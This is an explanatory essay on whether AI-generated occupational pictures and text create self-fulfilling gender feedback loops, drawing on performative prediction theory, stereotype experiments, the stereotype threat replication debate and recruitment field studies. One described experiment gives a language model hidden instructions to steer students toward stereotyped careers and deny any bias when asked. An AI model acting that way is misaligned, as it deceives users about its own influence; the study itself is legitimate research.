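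If the workforce is 20% women and the pictures mirror it, the entrants are also 20% women and the share stays the same. If the workforce is 45% women, mirroring keeps it at 45%. So the same job, with the same population and the same policy at the AI company, can stay at either share, depending on where it started.

In this case, a temporary change in the pictures could have a lasting effect. If women made up 20% of the workforce and a developer began showing equal numbers of men and women, 45% of entrants would be women. With 5% of workers replaced each year, women's share of the workforce would pass 35% after 18 years. If the developer then went back to mirroring, the share would still keep rising towards 45%. In the smooth model, the effect of a temporary change would eventually fade.

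Pictures that mirror the workforce are equally accurate whether AI has no influence, delays a change by years, or keeps a job at 20% that could just as well be at 45%. A developer therefore cannot tell which of these is happening by checking the pictures against the labor survey, and would need evidence about what entrants would do if they saw different pictures.

A similar problem arises in medicine, where a prediction model's measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does any good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can remain good at ranking patients by risk after doctors start to use it, even though its use harms patients. A helpful model may also seem to get worse, because doctors prevent some of the bad outcomes it predicted.

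### Performative stability

Computer scientists have a general theory of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the very outcomes that result from its use. In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it and ℓ for the error on one case Z:

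θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>Z∼D(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> ℓ(Z; θ)

The developer uses the model, collects the resulting data, retrains to find the best model for those data, and gets the same model back.

For default pictures, the setting is the share of women shown, *m*. If each woman in the workforce counts as 1 and each man as 0, and error is the squared difference from *m*, then average error is lowest when *m* equals women's share of the workforce. A developer who mirrors each new survey is therefore in effect retraining on it. A share is stable if showing it leads to a workforce with that same share. In the smooth example, only 40% is stable, as long as *k* is below 1. With the threshold, both 20% and 45% are stable.

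Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable point if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. For the smooth model with squared error, the response is weak enough exactly when *k* is below 1. The threshold violates this condition because raising the share shown from 34.9% to 35% changes the share among entrants by 25 percentage points. Sudden responses can also leave no stable point. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining keeps switching between high and low predictions. A job would behave like this if people avoided it whenever the pictures showed their own gender as common there.

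Their theory assumes that outcomes depend only on the current model. But a workforce changes more slowly, since most of this year's engineers were already engineers last year. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to populations that also depend on their previous state. In one of its examples, the new population is a mixture of the old one and the response to the current model, which has the same form as the turnover calculation above. The paper defines a stable pair as a population and a model that each leave the other unchanged. With the threshold, a workforce that is 20% women and pictures that show 20% women form one stable pair, and a workforce and pictures that are both at 45% form another.

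A stable outcome can still be bad, and minimizing error is a poor way to choose between the two pairs. The average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 when women hold 20% of the jobs and about 0.25 when they hold 45%. A developer who picked the pair with the lower error would choose the more segregated workforce, only because its workers' gender is easier to guess.

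## Do AI pictures and text change what people believe about jobs?

AI outputs can influence the workforce only if they first change what people think about jobs, or at least what people write and publish. Researchers have tested this step by showing people stereotyped, balanced or reversed material and then measuring their attitudes, estimates or choices. To interpret the results, we need to know how the material compared with the real workforce, because the accuracy defense covers only outputs that match an occupational statistic. An experiment with all-male pictures of engineers, for example, tests outputs that a consistent defender would already reject.

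### Image search

Researchers studied search engines before image generators. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) documented gender stereotypes in Google's image results for occupations. In an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), people who saw stereotyped search results favored men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped ones, according to *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*. This difference alone does not show which group changed. The same paper notes that stereotyped results did not alter people's thinking in that work, so the less stereotyped pictures may have weakened an existing preference for men.

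In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared Google image search results with 2019 US labor figures for 685 occupations. On average across occupations, men made up 54% of the workers and between 57% and 58% of the faces in the pictures, if we convert the researchers' scale into percentages. The search results exaggerated men's share only moderately.

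In March 2022, 423 people from a nationally representative US sample completed an experiment. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, drawn from a list of 54 that included astronauts, dressmakers and programmers, and uploaded a picture for each. Another group searched Google News for 22 occupations from the same list and uploaded a written description of each. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated which gender they most associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

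The main outcome was how far these ratings were from zero in either direction. Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than those in the control group, on a scale that runs to 1. Differences between groups were much larger for some occupations. People who searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, while those who searched for pictures rated it at −0.62. The text group as a whole did not differ from the control group, probably because the descriptions they uploaded often did not specify gender.

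These ratings measure associations, not beliefs about numbers. Someone can strongly associate engineering with men and still know the exact share of women in the field. Participants also chose their own pictures, so the researchers did not control how many women and men each person saw.

### The implicit association test

Several of these experiments use the *implicit association test* (IAT), which measures how quickly people sort words instead of asking what they believe. A word appears on a screen, and the participant presses one of two keys as fast as possible. In one part of the version that Guilbeault and colleagues used, participants press one key for words for men and science words, and the other for words for women and liberal arts words. The pairings then switch. Someone who links men with science should sort faster when those two categories share a key.

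The score, called *D*, is the difference between the person's average times under the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of their response times:

*D* = (average time with men and arts paired − average time with men and science paired) / standard deviation

Someone who averages 860 milliseconds under one arrangement and 800 under the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 60/300 = 0.2. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference to their speed.

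In the search experiment, the image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). It also scored 0.05 higher than the text group, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). Three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT results "suggestive" because these scores varied more between their two experiments than people's explicit ratings did.

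Psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is and what it measures. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* cites research in which implicit bias correlates with biased behavior. But a correlation does not show that shifting someone's score for a few minutes will change whom they hire, because people with high scores may differ from others in many ways that a few pictures don't change. A lower score after seeing pictures of female physicists is therefore weak evidence that anyone will treat female physicists differently.

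### Stereotyped, balanced and reversed pictures

The three studies in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* used an implicit association test (IAT) to test whether people link brilliance more with men than with women. The 1,881 US-based participants believed they were evaluating a prototype image generator. They chose prompts from a menu, and each prompt brought up four pictures that the researchers had made in advance with Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve of the prompts were occupations, six with a male stereotype, such as physicist and software developer, and six with a female one, such as nurse and librarian.

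The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared for each occupation. A baseline group saw only things like books, phones and birds. In Study 1, which included 833 people, the groups had these average scores:

| Pictures for each occupation | Average *D* score |
|---|---|
| No occupations, only objects and animals | 0.20 |
| All four show the stereotyped gender | 0.18 |
| Three show the stereotyped gender, one is random | 0.15 |
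| Two women and two men | 0.22 |
| All four show the opposite gender | 0.10 |

Neither group that saw stereotyped pictures scored higher than the baseline. The study could have missed only a small increase. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was an increase of 0.16 standard deviations for the all-stereotyped pictures and 0.09 for the sets with one random picture. The researchers suggest that people already held the stereotype, so a few more examples added little.

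Reversed pictures lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Balanced pictures did not lower it. None of the pictures measurably changed people's answers when the researchers asked them directly whether they associated brilliance with men.

Studies 2 and 3 did not clearly replicate the effect of reversed pictures. In Study 2, with 523 people, the group that saw them scored 0.13 standard deviations below the baseline group, which was not statistically significant. Its score was significantly lower only when compared with a group that took the IAT without seeing any pictures, and then barely (p = .049). In Study 3, with 525 people, the reversed-picture group scored slightly higher than the baseline. The researchers suggest that people may have been tired of news about diversity and AI, since the study ran in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration,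 but they have no direct evidence for this. A simple average of the three differences from the baseline is 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.01 to 0.24), so reversed pictures may have a small immediate effect or none.

No group saw pictures that matched the workforce, and both stereotyped conditions exaggerated the real skew. Women are 20.3% of US software developers in the figures the researchers cite, but only 2% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of software developers showed women. If the random fourth picture in the milder stereotyped condition came from that ordinary output, women appeared in about 0.5% of that condition's software developer pictures.

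As in the earlier calculation for a job with 20% women, a system that drew software developers in proportion to the workforce would still show only men in about 40% of its four-picture sets. Its users would often see what the all-stereotyped group saw, and otherwise something less skewed. Since the all-stereotyped pictures did not raise implicit bias, pictures that match the workforce probably would not raise it after one short session either. This gives the accuracy defense some support, but the IAT measured only links between gender and brilliance, not what participants thought about the share of women among software developers.

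The preferences mentioned earlier come from Study 3, where 44% of participants chose accurate proportions and 32% chose equal numbers. Women in the baseline group mostly preferred accuracy, but women who had just seen balanced or reversed pictures most often chose equal numbers. Men mostly preferred accuracy whatever they had seen. Developers who defend mirroring by citing users' preferences should therefore expect some of those preferences to change with the defaults.

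### Estimates of who does a job

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured beliefs about the workforce more directly. In their experiment on gender, participants looked at generated pictures of either six men or three men and three women, shown as accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors. Participants described the age, gender and race of each person, then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the United States. A separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

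Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw only pictures of men gave higher estimates of men's share, and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones. In a parallel experiment on race, participants saw pictures of chefs, dietitians or journalists who were either all white or from six racial groups. The varied pictures lowered estimates of the white share, but the all-white pictures did not significantly raise them.

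Some participants were told that AI had made the pictures, and others that an artist had. What they were told made no significant difference, so they apparently drew on the pictures without giving much weight to who had made them.

The all-male sets exaggerated men's share of the workforce, since none of these professions is entirely male. AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates of that share as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people had overestimated the share before. If a profession is close to evenly split, the mixed set is accurate, and its effect on estimates is desirable under the accuracy defense. If 90% of the workers are men, the same set could make people's estimates less accurate.

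The questions also came right after the pictures, and participants had just noted the gender of every face. They may have used the six pictures as a rough sample because they had little else to go on. The experiment shows that generated pictures can shift an estimate within minutes, but not that the new estimate lasts.

### Which pictures people pass on

Someone who uses the picture an AI system offers can spread a stereotype without changing their own beliefs. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) studied this kind of choice in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They collected 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva in 2024 and found that these tools exaggerated gender and racial stereotypes. They then ran five experiments with 2,994 US adults.

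When more of the available pictures were stereotypical, people were more likely to choose a stereotypical one. Their existing biases also contributed to this choice. Participants who were made aware of the stereotypes still chose pictures whose stereotypes seemed harmless, although this awareness could lead them to avoid ones that seemed harmful.

A generator's default picture of a male engineer looks harmless, so a teacher making a careers poster has little reason to reject it, even if she knows that the generator favors men. A warning label might therefore have less effect than changing the set of pictures on offer. The experiments varied how many stereotypical pictures were available, rather than comparing a set that matches the workforce with one that exaggerates its gender imbalance.

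### AI descriptions of character

Text can also influence how people judge others. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants in total. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored how strongly they associated each trait with men or women.

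In the first half of each experiment, participants judged 24 faces on their own, and on average they chose more stereotypically male traits for men than for women. They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had arranged in advance. Some groups received recommendations that fitted the gender stereotype, and others received recommendations that contradicted it.

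Stereotyped recommendations increased the bias that participants had shown on their own, and counter-stereotyped recommendations reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotyped recommendations but only 29% of the bias in counter-stereotyped ones. The difference arose mainly with male faces, because people were less willing to accept stereotypically female traits for men than stereotypically male traits for women.

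The third and fourth experiments replaced the highlighted traits with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Stereotyped and reversed descriptions again shifted people's choices in opposite directions. Neutral descriptions removed the measurable difference between men and women in the third experiment, but not in the fourth, where the model had more freedom in its wording.

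These effects are large, partly because the recommendations stayed on the screen while people chose. Participants could follow the advice without changing their general view of men and women. The experiments cannot test mirroring, because the recommendations concerned strangers' traits, which have no occupational statistics to mirror. The results are more relevant to a recruiter who reads an AI summary that calls a candidate "ambitious" or "supportive".

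### Career advice from a biased assistant

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether a writing assistant's stereotypes end up in what its users write. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for an invented recent graduate. The study used four short biographies, each mixing achievements, such as building a circuit prototype, with helpful work, such as counseling new students. Each had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

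Forty students wrote without AI. The others had to consult a version of Llama 3.3, a freely available language model, at least three times. For 42 of them, the model had hidden instructions to suggest male-stereotyped jobs to men and female-stereotyped jobs to women, and to deny any bias if asked. For the remaining 41, it was instructed to avoid stereotypical jobs and rely only on experience, skills and interests. Hossain and colleagues call this version neutral, but it differed from an assistant without special instructions.

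They counted a recommendation as stereotypical when the graduate's gender made up more than 60% of workers in the recommended occupation, according to BLS figures. They also had each model write 800 career plans on its own. The shares of stereotypical recommendations were:

| Assistant | Model writing alone | Students' plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% (18 of 40) |
| Told to avoid stereotypes | 35% | 39% (16 of 41) |
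| Told to follow stereotypes | 74% | 71% (30 of 42) |

Students who used the biased assistant made stereotypical recommendations almost as often as the model did. The difference from the group without AI was 26 percentage points, but the groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 47 points. That difference (p = .024) is not significant at the stricter threshold of .017 that Hossain and colleagues give for three comparisons, but the difference from the group with the other assistant meets that threshold (p = .004).

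The change was mostly in plans for women. Students with the biased assistant recommended a mostly female occupation in 70% of plans for female graduates, compared with 15% for students whose assistant avoided stereotypes. For male graduates, recommendations of mostly male occupations rose less, from 62% to 74%. Hossain and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to measure how much each plan described its subject as independent and driven. On average, 48% of sentences about women described them this way with the biased assistant, compared with 63% without AI, while descriptions of men hardly changed.

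None of the 42 students reported noticing anything unusual about the biased assistant's suggestions. They also rated their assistant's influence on their recommendations slightly lower than the other AI group rated theirs. People may misjudge how much an assistant has influenced them, although the instructions in this study deliberately concealed the bias.

The result does not show that an assistant that avoids stereotypes makes people less biased than using no AI, because the difference between 39% and 45% could easily be chance (p = .656). The assistant's rate was low because students using it recommended male-dominated occupations to about 60% of graduates of either gender. This treated men and women alike but steered both towards the same jobs.

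Neither assistant mirrored the workforce. When the biased model wrote alone, it gave none of its 400 female graduates a mostly male occupation, although many women work in such jobs, so the experiment tested a strong and intentional exaggeration of real differences. In an earlier experiment that Hossain and colleagues cite, by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023), a German-language writing assistant without measurable gender bias produced no measurable bias in students' texts.

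People may still write stereotypes when the AI's text avoids them. Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a writing tool suggested words that went against gender stereotypes, but the finished stories still leaned towards them. Users bring their own expectations and can ignore suggestions.

### Matched material, longer exposure and real decisions

The experiments differ in what they measured and in how their material compared with reality:

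| Experiment | Participants | Material compared with the real share | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 423 | Search pictures, moderately exaggerated on average | Gender associations 0.06 stronger than in the control group |
| *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* | 1,881 | Exaggerated, balanced or reversed | No increase in implicit bias from exaggerated pictures, inconsistent decrease from reversed ones |
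| AlDahoul and colleagues, gender study | 135 without pictures, plus picture groups | All men, or half men and half women | Estimates of men's share moved towards the pictures |
| Gao and colleagues | 2,994 | More or fewer stereotypical pictures, not set to a real share | People chose stereotypical pictures more often when more were available |
| Allan and colleagues | 782 | Character traits, with no real share to match | Choices moved towards the recommendations |
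| Hossain and colleagues | 123 | Exaggerated, or told to avoid stereotypes | Stereotypical career advice in 71% of plans, 45% without AI |

None of these experiments was designed to show people the real proportions. A direct test would show pictures of mechanical engineers, 11% of them women, to one group. Other groups would see only men, equal numbers of men and women, or no engineers. Everyone would then estimate women's share of the profession.

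The effect of matched pictures would probably depend on what people already believed. Participants in the experiment by Richter and colleagues guessed that 20% of chief executives were women. Pictures based on Fortune 500 companies might lower that guess, while pictures based on the broader BLS category might raise it. Either way, the guess would move closer to a real figure, so a defender of mirroring could call this learning. A critic would need to show that even an accurate belief about today's workforce discourages people from entering it.

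We also know little about the effects of long exposure. The sessions with AI-generated pictures in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* lasted about 15 minutes, while someone who uses an image generator at work may see thousands of pictures over several years. In the first two of those studies, people who used image generators more often expressed more sexist attitudes, with correlations between about 0.13 and 0.21 in the second. Repeated exposure might cause this, but people with such attitudes might also use the tools more, or both could depend on something else, such as occupation.

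The experiments also did not measure real career decisions. Hossain's students advised fictional people, and Allan's participants judged strangers. An effect on such tasks could disappear when a recruiter has a full application to read, or when a student has years of grades and family advice to consider. It could also grow if many people repeatedly rely on the same few systems. These experiments therefore give no usable estimate of *k*, the weight in the feedback loop model for how strongly AI outputs influence who enters a job.

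## Does stereotype threat strengthen the case?

The experiments on AI pictures and text mostly measured what people think about jobs or about others. A picture of an engineer might also affect the girls who see it without changing what they believe. *Stereotype threat* is the hypothesis that being reminded of a negative stereotype about one's group lowers one's performance. If default pictures had this effect, they could help keep engineering mostly male even if every girl who saw them knew the true employment figures.

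### How worry could lower a score

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the term "stereotype threat" in a 1995 paper about Black American students. In three experiments, they told some students that a test measured intellectual ability and others that it did not. In a fourth, they asked some students to state their race before the test. Appel and Weber (2017) report in *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?* that these small changes lowered the Black students' scores.

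In 1999 Steven Spencer, Steele and Diane Quinn applied the idea to women and mathematics. According to *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, women did worse than men on the researchers' test only when they had heard that it usually showed gender differences. FORRT's *Stereotype Threat*, a chapter in an open textbook, reports that women who heard this in one of the experiments were also more anxious.

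The proposed mechanism starts with three thoughts that clash, such as "I am a woman", "physics is important to me" and "people think women are bad at physics". The clash causes stress and worry, and the person tries to push the worry away. All of this takes up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it, so less is left for a hard problem. Even a woman who doesn't believe the stereotype and is confident that she is good at physics may worry that a mistake will confirm what others think.

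She may also start to avoid physics because the worry is unpleasant. Appel and Weber cite Cheryan and colleagues (2009) for this loss of interest. That study examined how a room's decor affects women's interest in computer science.

### From a picture to a statistic

Stereotype threat would therefore give pictures two ways to affect the workforce. Girls who are reminded of the stereotype might do worse on the exams that lead to an engineering degree, or they might stop wanting the degree, and either way fewer women would become engineers.

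A calculation shows how much the first effect could matter. Suppose boys and girls would otherwise have the same bell-shaped distribution of exam scores, equal numbers of each take the exam, and an engineering program admits everyone who scores at least one standard deviation above the average. About 15.9% of each group would get in. If threat lowers every girl's score by the same amount, the results are:

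| Drop in girls' scores, in standard deviations | Girls who get in | Girls' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 0.14 | 12.7% | 44% |
| 0.38 | 8.4% | 35% |
| 0.82 | 3.4% | 18% |

All three drops come from studies described below. An effect that sounds small can matter at a high cutoff, but even with the largest drop, girls' share of those above the cutoff would be higher than women's 11.2% share of American mechanical engineers. To bring girls' share that low, stereotype threat would have to lower every girl's score on the selection exam by more than one standard deviation.

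### Commercials and search results

In the best-known media experiments, Davies and colleagues (2002) showed some participants a set of television commercials that included gender-stereotypical ones, and showed others counter-stereotypical or neutral ones. Across these experiments and a 2005 follow-up, women who had seen the stereotypical commercials did worse on a math test, preferred verbal tasks to math tasks and were less interested in a leadership position. Men were unaffected or showed the opposite effect. If the commercials had worked simply by making viewers think of being bad at math, men should have done worse too.

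Appel and Weber combined 33 experiments on media stereotypes, with 1,831 participants. On average, members of the stereotyped group scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on test performance or on identification with the subject. People outside the group showed no significant change. Appel and Weber conclude that the evidence supports stereotype threat, but the experiments averaged only about 55 participants. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.38 less than a third of the time. Small studies like these tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the average is probably too high if nonsignificant results went unpublished.

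Many of the media experiments, including the commercials, showed negative or demeaning portrayals of a group, while a default picture of an engineer as a man in a hard hat does not portray women at all. At most, a long run of such pictures suggests that women are rare in engineering. Some researchers have created threat by showing people that their group is underrepresented in a field. If seeing this triggers threat, a system that mirrors the workforce could trigger it too, because a set of pictures with 11 women among 100 engineers also shows that women are rare.

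In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used material closer to AI outputs. They showed participants fictional photo-search results containing errors, such as a photo of a woman wrongly returned for "oven". Errors that fitted a stereotype caused little immediate change in beliefs, attitudes or behavior towards the stereotyped group. However, they made participants feel worse than other errors did, and this effect was stronger for women than for men. This fits the idea that stereotypes cause discomfort, but the study did not test whether the discomfort lowers performance.

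### The effect shrinks in larger studies

The main problem for stereotype threat is that large, carefully planned studies have found little or no effect on women's math scores. Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, put the average effect between 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations. *Publication bias* can make these averages misleading, because studies with positive results are published more often than studies without them.

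In *Does stereotype threat influence performance of girls in stereotyped domains?*, Flore and Wicherts (2015) estimated an average stereotype threat effect of 0.22 for schoolgirls but also found evidence of publication bias. Zigerell (2017) reanalyzed an influential 2008 meta-analysis using several corrections for this bias. Some hardly changed the estimate, while others brought it close to zero, so the corrections alone don't establish how large the real effect is.

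Stoet and Geary (2012), in *Can Stereotype Threat Explain the Gender Gap in Mathematics Performance and Achievement?*, counted attempts to repeat the 1999 result and found that 55% had succeeded. But half of the attempts had adjusted participants' scores for earlier math results, which can produce false positives. Of the attempts without this adjustment, only 30% succeeded.

Most of the experiments also took place in laboratories, under conditions not found in real exams. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019), in *Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely*, selected 45 results from 3,532 people tested under more realistic conditions. The average effect was 0.14, and they again found signs of publication bias. A default picture is at most a subtle reminder of a stereotype. Subtle reminders generally had weaker effects than blatant ones, such as saying outright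 that one group does worse, according to PsyPost's *Largest meta analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range*.

Researchers can avoid publication bias by submitting a *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and commits to publishing the results whatever they show. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2019) used this format in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils, most of them 13 or 14 years old. Within each class, they randomly assigned pupils to read that boys and girls had scored either differently or the same on the upcoming math test.

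The girls who read about a difference did no worse, even on the ten hardest questions. Neither math anxiety nor identification with mathematics or with being a girl changed the result. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts treated four hypotheses as equally likely before seeing the data, and afterward gave "no effect" a probability of 96%. Most of the schools they approached declined to take part, so the pupils were not a random sample.

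Several laboratories then repeated a well-known American experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005), in which women did worse on a math test when told it measured gender differences. The original effect was 0.82 standard deviations among 45 women. In the *Registered Replication Report*, which combines eight replications, it was 0.006 among 822 women, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* reports that another preregistered study, in a British mathematics competition, also found no effect.

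Warne (2021) concludes that the effect on women and girls is not real and that publication bias, small samples and questionable research practices explain the positive results. The replications fit this view, although they cannot rule out a very small effect. A drop of 0.15, the most the confidence interval allows, would still reduce girls' share in the example above from 50% to 44%. But this limit applies to women who had heard about gender differences just before the test. The effect of a picture seen weeks earlier would presumably be smaller.

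### The defenders' conditions

Psychologists who still defend the hypothesis argue that many replications did not test it properly. Murphy, in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, says that threat impairs performance only when three conditions are all met. The person must be worried about the stereotype at that moment, the result must matter for her future or her identity, and the test must push her to the limit of her ability. On an easy test, she may do better because she wants to prove the stereotype wrong.

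The Dutch pupils' test did not count towards their grades, and they answered about 60% of the questions correctly, so Murphy could say that the test was neither important nor hard enough. But a few researchers have tested the hypothesis before real placement exams or paid people for correct answers, and Flore, Mulder and Wicherts report that the effects in those studies were absent or negligible. Some defenders reply that girls feel threatened in any real exam, so no comparison group is free of threat. That may be true, but it would make the hypothesis very hard to test in real exams, where it matters most. *The uniformity of stereotype threat* (2022) found that the effect did not depend on how well people had done before, which casts further doubt on the conditions.

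Even if Murphy is right, her conditions make stereotype threat less useful to critics of mirroring. A girl usually sees a generated picture of an engineer in a worksheet or on a website, not during a difficult exam that will decide her future. Appel and Weber point out that people may also mentally separate media from a later test, because its makers have nothing to do with the test. To affect her performance, the picture would have to leave a worry that returns during the exam.

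Murphy also argues that the effect on women's math scores has faded because the stereotype has weakened, while the effect of racial stereotypes on Black people's scores persists. If so, a developer should worry more about race than gender. But the evidence on race is less settled than Murphy suggests. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect on students at a historically Black university, whether a Black woman or a white man ran the experiment. A much larger test, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, was planned for about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. Its team was working on the final analyses in December 2024, according to an update that a reader quoted on the blog of Inzlicht, a psychologist who contributed to the early research and now doubts it.

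### Interest instead of scores

Murphy also replies that critics confuse threat with one of its possible results. A woman can feel judged through a stereotype and still do well on the test, and the feeling may affect whether she stays in the field. In a comment on Murphy's post, one of the researchers behind the 1999 experiments adds that Steele's earliest version of the theory, in 1992, concerned Black students' achievement and dropping out of school, not test scores. Decisions to enter or leave a field matter more for an occupational statistic than a few lost points on a test, since far fewer girls than boys choose engineering.

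*Making the Implicit Explicit* offers some evidence from real decisions. More than 800 students at a selective American university took an implicit association test on gender and science, and a random group learned their results. Women who learned their results took fewer science and engineering courses and chose such majors less often, while men did the opposite. The researchers call this consistent with stereotype threat. But the decline was concentrated among lower-income, minority and lower-ability women. The theory predicts the strongest effects for people who care most about a subject, which is why the Dutch team had chosen high achievers. Learning that you link science with men is also quite different from seeing a picture of a male engineer. A student might take such a result as advice about where she belongs, without worrying about confirming a stereotype.

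### Studies with AI-generated material

There is little direct evidence on whether AI causes stereotype threat. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) called for research into whether chatbot text does so. The closest experiments since then have measured belief in stereotypes instead. In *Stereo-Typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025) tested 990 people and found that women were more likely to believe that men are better at math when the chatbot making the claim appeared to be typing. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, which reports on 2,774 adults, found that lifelike features made the same claim more believable to politically conservative women, but not to liberal women or conservative men.

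Both papers mention a broader kind of threat, the fear that others will devalue one's group, as a possible explanation. Neither reports test scores or career choices, and in both the chatbot states the stereotype outright, which a default picture does not. No published experiment seems to have measured how girls perform after seeing AI-generated pictures of engineers.

### The loop without stereotype threat

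Critics who make the self-fulfilling argument should therefore give almost no weight to the claim that default pictures lower girls' test scores. The large studies found no such effect from stronger reminders of the stereotype, and the conditions under which it might still occur rarely hold when someone looks at a picture. The claim that pictures discourage girls by making them worry about the stereotype has been tested less thoroughly, so it remains possible, but critics cannot treat it as established.

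The argument does not depend on either claim. A girl could lose interest in engineering because she sees few women in it and expects to feel out of place, or she could never consider it at all. A recruiter could prefer male applicants without affecting how well any woman performs. Without stereotype threat, *k* in the feedback loop model would be lower only by the amount it contributed. But critics would lose their explanation of how a picture could hurt the exam results of a girl who rejects the stereotype and wants to be an engineer.

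## Do pictures of workers change who enters an occupation?

Two large field experiments went beyond beliefs and test scores to measure which jobs people applied for or which degrees they chose. Neither used AI-generated material, and both exposed people to something more forceful than a default picture.

### A photograph in a recruitment email

Delfino (2024), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, studied why few men enter jobs held mostly by women. In autumn 2017 she worked with one of the main British recruiters of social workers, an occupation that is more than 70% female. The recruiter offers two years of paid training on the job. Eligible people who fill in a short online form receive an email inviting them to apply, and Delfino randomly varied this email. Candidates did not know they were in a study, and recruiters did not know which version each candidate had received.

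The email showed a photograph of a real social worker, either a man or a woman, who greeted the candidate by name. It also gave the share of an earlier cohort who had received high marks for their work with families, either 66% or 89%. Delfino used these figures, both from the recruiter's records, to change candidates' expectations of their own success. Her surveys suggest that the lower figure made talent seem to matter more, since a talented person has little chance to stand out in a job where nearly everyone does well.

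The sample consisted of 5,417 people, 1,013 of them men. Of these, 807 men and 3,513 women received one of the four experimental emails, and the rest received the ordinary one, with no photograph or figure. Roughly half of the men and 60% of the women applied and stayed in the process. Delfino reports these effects, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals worked out here from her standard errors:

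| Change to the email | Men's applications | Women's applications |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a man instead of a woman | −2.3 (−9.2 to 4.6) | −5.1 (−8.2 to −2.0) |
| 66% with high marks instead of 89% | +7.5 (0.6 to 14.4) | −1.4 (−4.5 to 1.7) |

Seeing a photograph of a man in the job did not make men more likely to apply, although the interval includes increases of up to 4.6 percentage points. The lower success figure raised men's applications by about 14%, and the men it attracted were more likely to receive an offer. It raised applications by 17 percentage points among men who knew little about social work, compared with 1 point among men who knew the job better. The photograph had no clear effect on either group.

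The photograph did change beliefs. When Delfino showed the emails to other people, those who saw a woman expected women's share of the applicants to be five or six percentage points higher than those who saw a man did. Generated faces similarly shifted estimates of who does a job in the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues. But in Delfino's experiment, the shift in beliefs came with no increase in men's applications. An experiment that measures only beliefs can therefore overstate the influence of pictures.

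In a second experiment, Delfino emailed 2,877 people who had signed up at recruitment events at 52 universities. Men were twice as likely to visit the recruiter's website if the email showed male workers, but no more likely to apply.

### Why the male photograph put some women off

Women were less likely to apply after seeing a photograph of a man, even though most social workers are women. The male photograph reduced women's applications by about 9 points in emails with the lower success figure and by about 1 point in emails with the higher one. Relative to the ordinary email, it reduced women's applications by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

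One explanation is that women saw the photograph as a sign of whom the employer wanted. In Delfino's surveys, women were 30 points more likely to think the employer wanted to attract people of their gender if the email showed a woman. A picture of a social worker in a news story is no such sign, because no employer chose it to attract applicants. But a company that puts a generated picture in its own job advertisement might send that sign by accident if it accepts whatever the image generator produces by default.

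The result for men is less clear at later stages of the hiring process. Among workers who completed the program, men made up 21% of those recruited with a male photograph, 16% of those recruited with a female photograph, and 21% of those recruited with the ordinary email. The male photograph therefore did not raise men's share above its usual level. Only 43 men in the four experimental groups accepted a job, so the gap between the two photograph groups could have disappeared if a few people had decided differently.

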